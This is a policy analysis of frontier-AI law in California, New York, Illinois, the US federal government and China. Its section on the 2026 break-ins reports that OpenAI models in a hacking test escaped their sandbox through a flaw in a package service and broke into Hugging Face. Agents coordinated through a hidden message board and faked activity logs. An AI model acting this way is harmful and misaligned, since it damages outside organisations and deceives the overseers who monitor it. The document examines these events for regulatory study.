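SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking them. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 gives no agency the power to test models or inspect companies, and no agency can order an audit.

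SB 53 includes some planned adaptation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, taking account of new evidence and of federal and international standards. The department can only recommend, so any change needs a new law. The required review also omits the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the first to cause problems.

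### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability and switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. According to KQED, the models were working in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service for fetching software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI said they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

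The research groups METR and Redwood Research later studied the episode with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents faked parts of their activity logs. Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Duball also reports unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. By 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 third parties of misaligned activity by its models.

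At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" that would have required OpenAI to report it under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the cases at Anthropic and Meta or the hijacked German website.

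That reading is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is more doubtful for the fourth kind, deception against the developer. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that defeats the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so if agents forged logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the test was not designed to elicit that behavior.

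The state could still argue that the episode did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that no court has interpreted. Snow also testified before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. An official who knew only that models had left a sandbox during a hacking test had less reason to see deception. The fourth category is weak in practice because the developer holds the evidence that would show whether it applies.

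The public's information came from the companies, their victims, journalists and researchers. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 did not require that contact. Even a formal incident report would have gone to the state in confidence. If the Office of Emergency Services keeps to its August interpretation, its first annual summary could count none of the year's well-known break-ins as incidents.

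According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face by asking California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. The law had already been in force for about six months when the models attacked, and its drafters had named both loss of control and autonomous cyberattacks in the statute. But they set the reporting threshold at injury or catastrophe, which excluded the near misses and smaller harms that would have given the earliest warning. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report.

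### What California has enforced

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public allegation of a breach within six weeks of the law taking effect. In its framework, OpenAI had promised special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to the watchdog, OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without those safeguards.

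A second complaint followed in September. In May, OpenAI had published a framework to satisfy SB 53. In it, the company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-6 Astra and two versions of GPT-5.6 without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies and points to evaluations under its separate Preparedness Framework, which does not assess loss of control.

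The watchdog has a serious argument under the text of SB 53. A large developer must follow its own framework and publish a summary of the assessments it makes under that framework. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should have published the results, and if it didn't, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI's best reply would be that the Preparedness evaluations are the assessments its framework refers to, but that would not explain the missing assessment for loss of control. The penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million.

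The state acted more slowly than the watchdog but went further, suing OpenAI in mid-November. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack by September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance.

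Public nuisance is a long-standing claim against conduct that unreasonably harms the community, and it needs no AI statute. Deceptive safety claims could breach SB 53, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's general consumer law also covers deception. The state could therefore win without relying on SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December, and in August Bauer-Kahan called it "unclear" whether anyone was complying. The attorney general's action gives some support to the view that general law can deal with AI, although it came four months after the attack became public and depended on OpenAI's own disclosures.

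### The New York and Illinois versions

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with a close copy of California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version does not require audits or protect whistleblowers, and that its fines are lower than those first proposed.

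Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Definitions modelled on California's |
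| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding. But New York copied California's definition of an incident word for word, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case if New York officials interpreted the definition as California's did.

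New York is better placed to correct such a mistake. It is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, which must file disclosure statements and renew them every two years. The office can make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, including on what happens after an incident. From 2028 it must also recommend updates to the act. California's agencies have no comparable rulemaking power, so widening the reporting duty there would require legislation. A New York rule that went far beyond the statutory definition might be challenged in court, but the office could try one within months.

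Illinois made the larger addition by becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Incident reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). An auditor might have caught a missing risk tier, but a compliance audit is less useful when a developer promises too little in its framework, because the developer can keep every promise and still take large risks.

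Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all three states. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). The laws are similar enough that a company with one safety team and one set of models can follow the strictest rule on each point, which means 72-hour reports and, from 2028, annual audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Federal preemption could still displace all of these laws.

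### Transparency as a starting point

John Bailey defends this model in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandated transparency the right starting point when AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* likewise presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology.

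The first year partly supports this. A company can revise its framework as it learns, and OpenAI's covers harmful manipulation, a danger that SB 53 does not mention. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's promises against its releases because both were public. SB 53 failed in its definition of an incident, the part most like a prescriptive rule. Even a transparency law has to specify what companies must disclose, and that specification can go out of date.

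Bailey's argument is weaker on what companies choose to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". SB 53 may encourage vague commitments because they are harder to break than precise ones, and breaking a commitment can bring penalties and bad publicity. Companies were already retreating from some voluntary promises, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes its reasons.

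Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors support SB 53 as a first step and name three areas where California needs to do more, including the capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. The Hugging Face inquiry illustrates how much outsiders still depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

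Supporters of SB 1047 believe its audits would have helped here. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have advanced state policy by about two years. Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though nobody can test that claim. Mandatory audits would at least have given outsiders a right of access without OpenAI's permission, but an auditor visiting once a year might not have found the flaw in the package service before the models did.

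The Carnegie paper also calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more near misses, but a small office would have to sort through more reports, most of them minor. Legislators could limit the burden by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its developer's control, whether or not anyone is hurt. That test would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and an engineer could apply it without estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

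The last area is AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress far faster than it is today. SB 53 provides limited oversight of this because it requires its most detailed public disclosures when a model is released. A developer could use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, and that one to build another, without publishing a transparency report on any of them. The developer's framework would still have to cover extensive internal use, and the developer would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. If AI shortened the time between model generations to weeks, several generations could pass between summaries.

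## The US federal government: voluntary testing and unpassed bills

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The federal government relies on testing agreements that companies can decline, while the White House has tried to stop states from writing their own rules. The administration favoured deregulation, but its approach shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Two months later, the administration asked developers to show it their strongest models before release.

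### From opposing state laws to reviewing models

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had written an amendment to the ban, turned against it because it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children. House Republicans later considered putting a ban into the annual defence bill, but Fox News reported that they pulled back.

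President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering federal agencies in December 2025 to take steps to preempt state AI laws, as Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order*. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, an agency rule made under such an act, or a court judgment. California's SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

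The White House also pressured individual states. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) describes a memo to Utah legislator Fiefia that called his AI bill unfixable and contrary to the administration's agenda. A White House official replied that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that the federal campaign discouraged state legislatures from regulating AI. It did not stop New York and Illinois from completing their frontier-model laws after the December order.

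Trump signed a second order on 2 June 2026, this one providing for government review of the models themselves before release, but not for regulating them. Cooper and colleagues, lawyers at Jenner & Block, connect the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. They do not name Mythos, but it is the most likely trigger, given the timing and the order's focus on hacking. A few weeks earlier, the White House had abruptly withdrawn a previous version after technology executives had assembled for the signing. Officials then cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

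### How the June review works

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. The model's developer may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. After that, the developer releases the model first to "trusted partners", chosen with the government, and later to everyone else.

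The developer can skip any of these steps without penalty. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models, so officials who find a serious danger can only try to persuade the company to wait. Levi and colleagues expect commercial pressure to encourage some participation, because a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

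A benchmark measures a model's abilities directly, unlike the compute thresholds in European and Californian law, and agencies can revise it without a vote in Congress. However, this benchmark covers only hacking, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have set the threshold sensibly. The review is also tied to a model's release, but the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI.

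The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not.

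The White House's AI review framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the request. Their complaint was partly about competition, since the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. There is good reason to keep a hacking test secret, because developers could train their models to pass it, but that reason does not apply to the procedures for requesting a review or protecting a company's data.

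The order disclaimed any power to block a release, but the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic the same month, which left developers exposed to sudden restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued that the episode showed the need for a federal framework that is transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate.

### CAISI's limited capacity

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the federal government under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that developers already work with CAISI on evaluations before release, and argues that the government can contribute things no company has, such as classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. Cooper and colleagues report that CAISI had recently expanded its testing agreements, which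 still let each company decide when and how to take part.

CAISI has a small budget. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, puts it at $15 million, somewhat above Kornbluh's estimate. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the centre has also lost senior people, including Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and describes it as sidelined and under-resourced. The June order fits that description, since it gave the NSA's director the decision on which models to cover.

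Making the tests compulsory would not alone fix this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require developers to submit models to CAISI. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release their models if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Without them, it would do little more than delay releases.

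### Why Congress moves slowly

A bill on frontier AI has to pass through several committees, each of which can change or delay it. The House sent the FRONTIER Act, the leading proposal, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The science committee also has its own bill, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a drafting session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

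Most bills then need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Senators can pass budget measures with a simple majority, and Republicans tried that route for the 2025 ban on state laws. The Center for American Progress expects any new attempt to fall outside the budget process and need 60 votes. Safety duties for AI developers would also need 60, because they have little to do with taxes or spending. Fiefia said in March that Congress will not act and is unable to.

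The delay would continue after a law passed, because the main House bills leave important details to agency rules. An agency usually has to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and explain its final rule, and the companies affected can then sue. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which gives a developer a better chance of overturning a rule based on vague wording. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write three essential rules, but that deadline would not limit how long courts take to review them.

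### The House bills

In the first week of June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated the same day as the president's order. According to Trahan's office, the draft would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. It would also give CAISI a permanent basis in law and a budget of up to $100 million a year.

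Unlike the state laws, the draft would require every large developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by CAISI, to judge whether its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An IVO could therefore object to a weak promise even if the company had kept it, whereas an ordinary compliance audit would pass it. Trahan's office argues that private assessors are more agile than a regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about a similar proposal, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent. It has a point about independence, since the developer would choose and presumably pay its own assessor.

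In exchange, the draft would, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would cover a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and injured people could still sue under state common law. Trahan's office describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new national version. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the wording could preempt all three.

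Members of both parties opposed the draft. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan did both. On 23 July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer. All of them have trained, or begun training, a model above California's compute threshold. The duties increase with size:

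- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain an IVO with access to unredacted records at any time.

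*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that the spending test covers laboratories with modest revenue and very large budgets, which California's revenue test would miss. A laboratory with almost no revenue would still be in the lowest tier. The federal government would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer choose their standards entirely by themselves.

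The bill shortens the deadline for incident reports from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours. Its definition of an incident may matter more, because the summary includes loss of control and doesn't mention California's condition that it cause death or injury. If the final text is that broad, it would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

The largest addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending catastrophe on roughly the same scale as in California's law. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation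 per day.

This power would cover models that never leave the company. Whether the EU's AI Act covers them is disputed. The threshold is high, and the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met it. The bill would also allow federal bodies to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would discourage officials from improvising with export controls again, although they might still cite a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

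Under the bill, officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary includes no power to lower them. As training methods improve, developers may build dangerous models with less computation, and Congress would have to act again to bring those models under the law.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, nonetheless called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a July release by the sponsors, reproduced by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes the outside checks but objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers, whom the earlier draft had protected from retaliation. The bill also gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security most of the duties that the draft had assigned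 to CAISI. The Under Secretary's office would have to recruit specialists while writing three rules in 180 days.

### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators were working on a different approach in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that their bill would give developers a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

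Majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. By mid-September they had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts. An older Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment, as Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) notes.

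| | June House draft | FRONTIER Act, July version | Senate draft, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports; no expiry date in the summary | Would override state AI laws; exact scope unknown |
| Outside checks | Audits and an IVO for every large developer | Annual audits for large developers; an IVO for very large ones | Unsettled |
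| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Unknown |
| Power over models | Penalties and court injunctions for breaking the rules | Temporary orders to suspend development, release or internal use | Power to block a release |
| Status | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In committee; sponsor revising it | Under negotiation, no published text |

A duty of care would stay useful longer than a list of precautions, because the precautions that count as reasonable change with the technology. But it would leave developers unsure what the law required until an agency or a court had applied it. The power to block a release would be stronger than any power in the June order, but it would do little about a model that causes harm during testing.

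### After the November midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

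Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set limits on AI quickly in the next Congress. A new committee could build expertise, but Hickenlooper wants it to complement the existing ones, so it would not reduce the number of committees that can hold up a bill. Hickok and Rotenberg worry more about secrecy, and blame Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023.

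On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. They would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The Democratic victory makes a stronger federal law more likely, but the main disagreement remains because Trump and many Republicans want preemption.

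### The argument over preemption

Supporters of preemption want one national rule. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) warns that a patchwork of state laws would discourage companies from operating nationwide and make it harder to compete with China. It argues that, at a minimum, states should not regulate large frontier models beyond their borders, because such rules affect interstate commerce. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, also promises a uniform standard to replace the state patchwork.

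The three state frontier laws are largely compatible, though a patchwork is a real concern where state laws conflict. The federal government has a stronger claim to testing than the states do, because no state has comparable access to classified intelligence or weapons expertise. Congress could use that advantage and still let states require audits or incident reports.

Opponents want a federal floor, meaning minimum duties that states can exceed. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They also wanted the government rather than companies to set binding safety standards.

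State experiments can expose a bad rule before the whole country adopts it. California's definition of an incident failed within months, and New York's new office may be able to correct the same weakness through rulemaking. Under the FRONTIER Act, New York could not make that correction, and the federal government would have to make it instead. But a federal rule would protect people in all the states that have no frontier AI law.

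The June House draft would preempt more state laws than the July bill, but its preemption would expire after three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to return to the subject. The July bill probably spares California's training-data law, but its summary gives no end date for preemption. Combining the July bill's narrower scope with the June draft's three-year limit would give developers a single frontier standard for a while and return power to the states if Congress failed to update it.

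Fortune's commentary urges Congress not to let this dispute derail safety legislation. That is difficult when some members will support a safety law only if it displaces state rules, and others only if it does not. The 2025 ban and the December order offered states no federal safety rules in return for giving up their own. The FRONTIER Act would at least provide audits and a power to stop a dangerous model.

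## China: quick narrow rules before a general AI law

China, like the United States, has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. But it has had binding rules on AI since 2022, because its ministries write them for one use at a time. The EU put its rules into a single act and then postponed much of it, while China's rules on chatbots and on AI companions took effect within seven months of their first drafts.

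### Why ministries are faster than the legislature

A Chinese statute has to pass the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, while "interim measures" need only the agreement of the ministries that issue them, and the public may get a month to comment. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes the measures on generative AI as a binding national regulation, not a law. The ministries built them on existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which supply most of the penalties, so they had to decide only what generative AI services must do.

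The general AI law has moved far more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025, according to a commentary by legal scholar Zhang Linghan quoted in the newsletter Geopolitechs. Over those three years, ministries brought three sets of AI rules into force.

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces the system back to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and forbid them to use a customer's shopping habits to set unreasonably different prices. The table gives the main rules' starting dates, taken from Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and, for labelling, from *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan,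 2026).

| Subject of the rules | In force since |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, such as news feeds and search rankings | 1 March 2022 |
| "Deep synthesis", such as cloned voices and virtual people | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI services for the public | 15 August 2023 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 |
| Human-like companion services | 15 July 2026 |

### How the generative AI measures changed after comment

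The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate" (English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, in *Translation*). No developer could promise that, because language models sometimes produce false statements.

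Comments closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved a new version internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Seven agencies issued it on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. The final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), differs from the draft on most of the points that would have cost companies money:

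| | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside a company | Unclear | Exempt unless the company offers the service to the public |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
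| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though other laws still provide for fines |

The CAC now mostly requires companies to make an effort, rather than to achieve results as it first demanded. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from legal experts and from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. The additional signatories included the ministries of science and industry, which are responsible for promoting AI as well as regulating it. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) linked the looser text to China's wish to compete for leadership in the technology.

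Some provisions became stricter. The final measures cover foreign services that people in mainland China can use, and the CAC can have other agencies block a service that does not comply. During an inspection, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give officials technical help.

The exemption for internal work probably matters most for frontier models. It lets laboratories experiment without asking permission, but the measures would not cover a model that escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

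### Labels and AI companions

When the generative AI measures came into force, companies had to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but had no benchmark for doing so. Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explain that TC260, the CAC's technical standards group, issued one several months later. For the labelling rules, the CAC had a national standard ready in advance, and both took effect on the same day. The EU's high-risk rules stalled for lack of such standards. The CAC has an easier task because the group that writes its standards works for it.

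The rules on companions began with a danger that Chinese officials had seen mostly in other countries. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy discussions often cite the American lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot. In September 2025, an official safety framework listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk. The CAC published a draft regulation on 27 December, took comments until 25 January 2026 and issued the final measures with four other agencies on 10 April. They took effect on 15 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

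Companies again won concessions. The draft could have covered almost any chatbot that responds to feelings, but Latham & Watkins report that the final text covers only "ongoing emotional interaction" and excludes customer service, work assistants and educational tools. The draft also required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on their conversations, while the final version requires this only for sensitive personal information. That change spared companies a serious burden, since almost all of them use conversations to improve their models.

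The draft let guardians permit minors to use emotional companions, but the final measures are stricter on this point and ban virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users who seem dependent how long they have been talking. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a breach has harmed someone's life or health, so a large company has more to fear from an order to stop the service.

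### What a company files and who tests the model

The registry began with the 2022 rules on algorithms. According to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, companies file the form of their service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-evaluation report. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* describes two routes added for generative AI. A company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own model must *file* it, while a company whose application uses a model that somebody else has already filed need only *register* the application with a local office.

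A company that files a model has to assess it first. The TC260 standard, which the research centre CSET has translated, calls for a library of forbidden keywords and banks of test questions. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* shows that a sample passes if it contains none of 31 listed safety risks. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy that sells help with filings, gives these pass marks:

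- People must check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass.
- The model must answer 1,000 test questions, at least 90 per cent of them acceptably.
- It must refuse at least 95 per cent of 300 questions that it ought to refuse.
- A further 300 harmless questions check that it does not refuse too much.

These tests suit a service whose mistakes are offensive or politically unwelcome, but they would be far too loose for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, because one bad answer in a thousand might be enough.

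The company sends its filing to the CAC's local office, which forwards it to the central office for final approval. The tool appears in the public registry only after that approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, 11 companies had approval to serve the public. By 28 February 2026, there were 796 filed services and 481 registered applications (Digital Policy Alert), and by 30 June there were 988 and 598.

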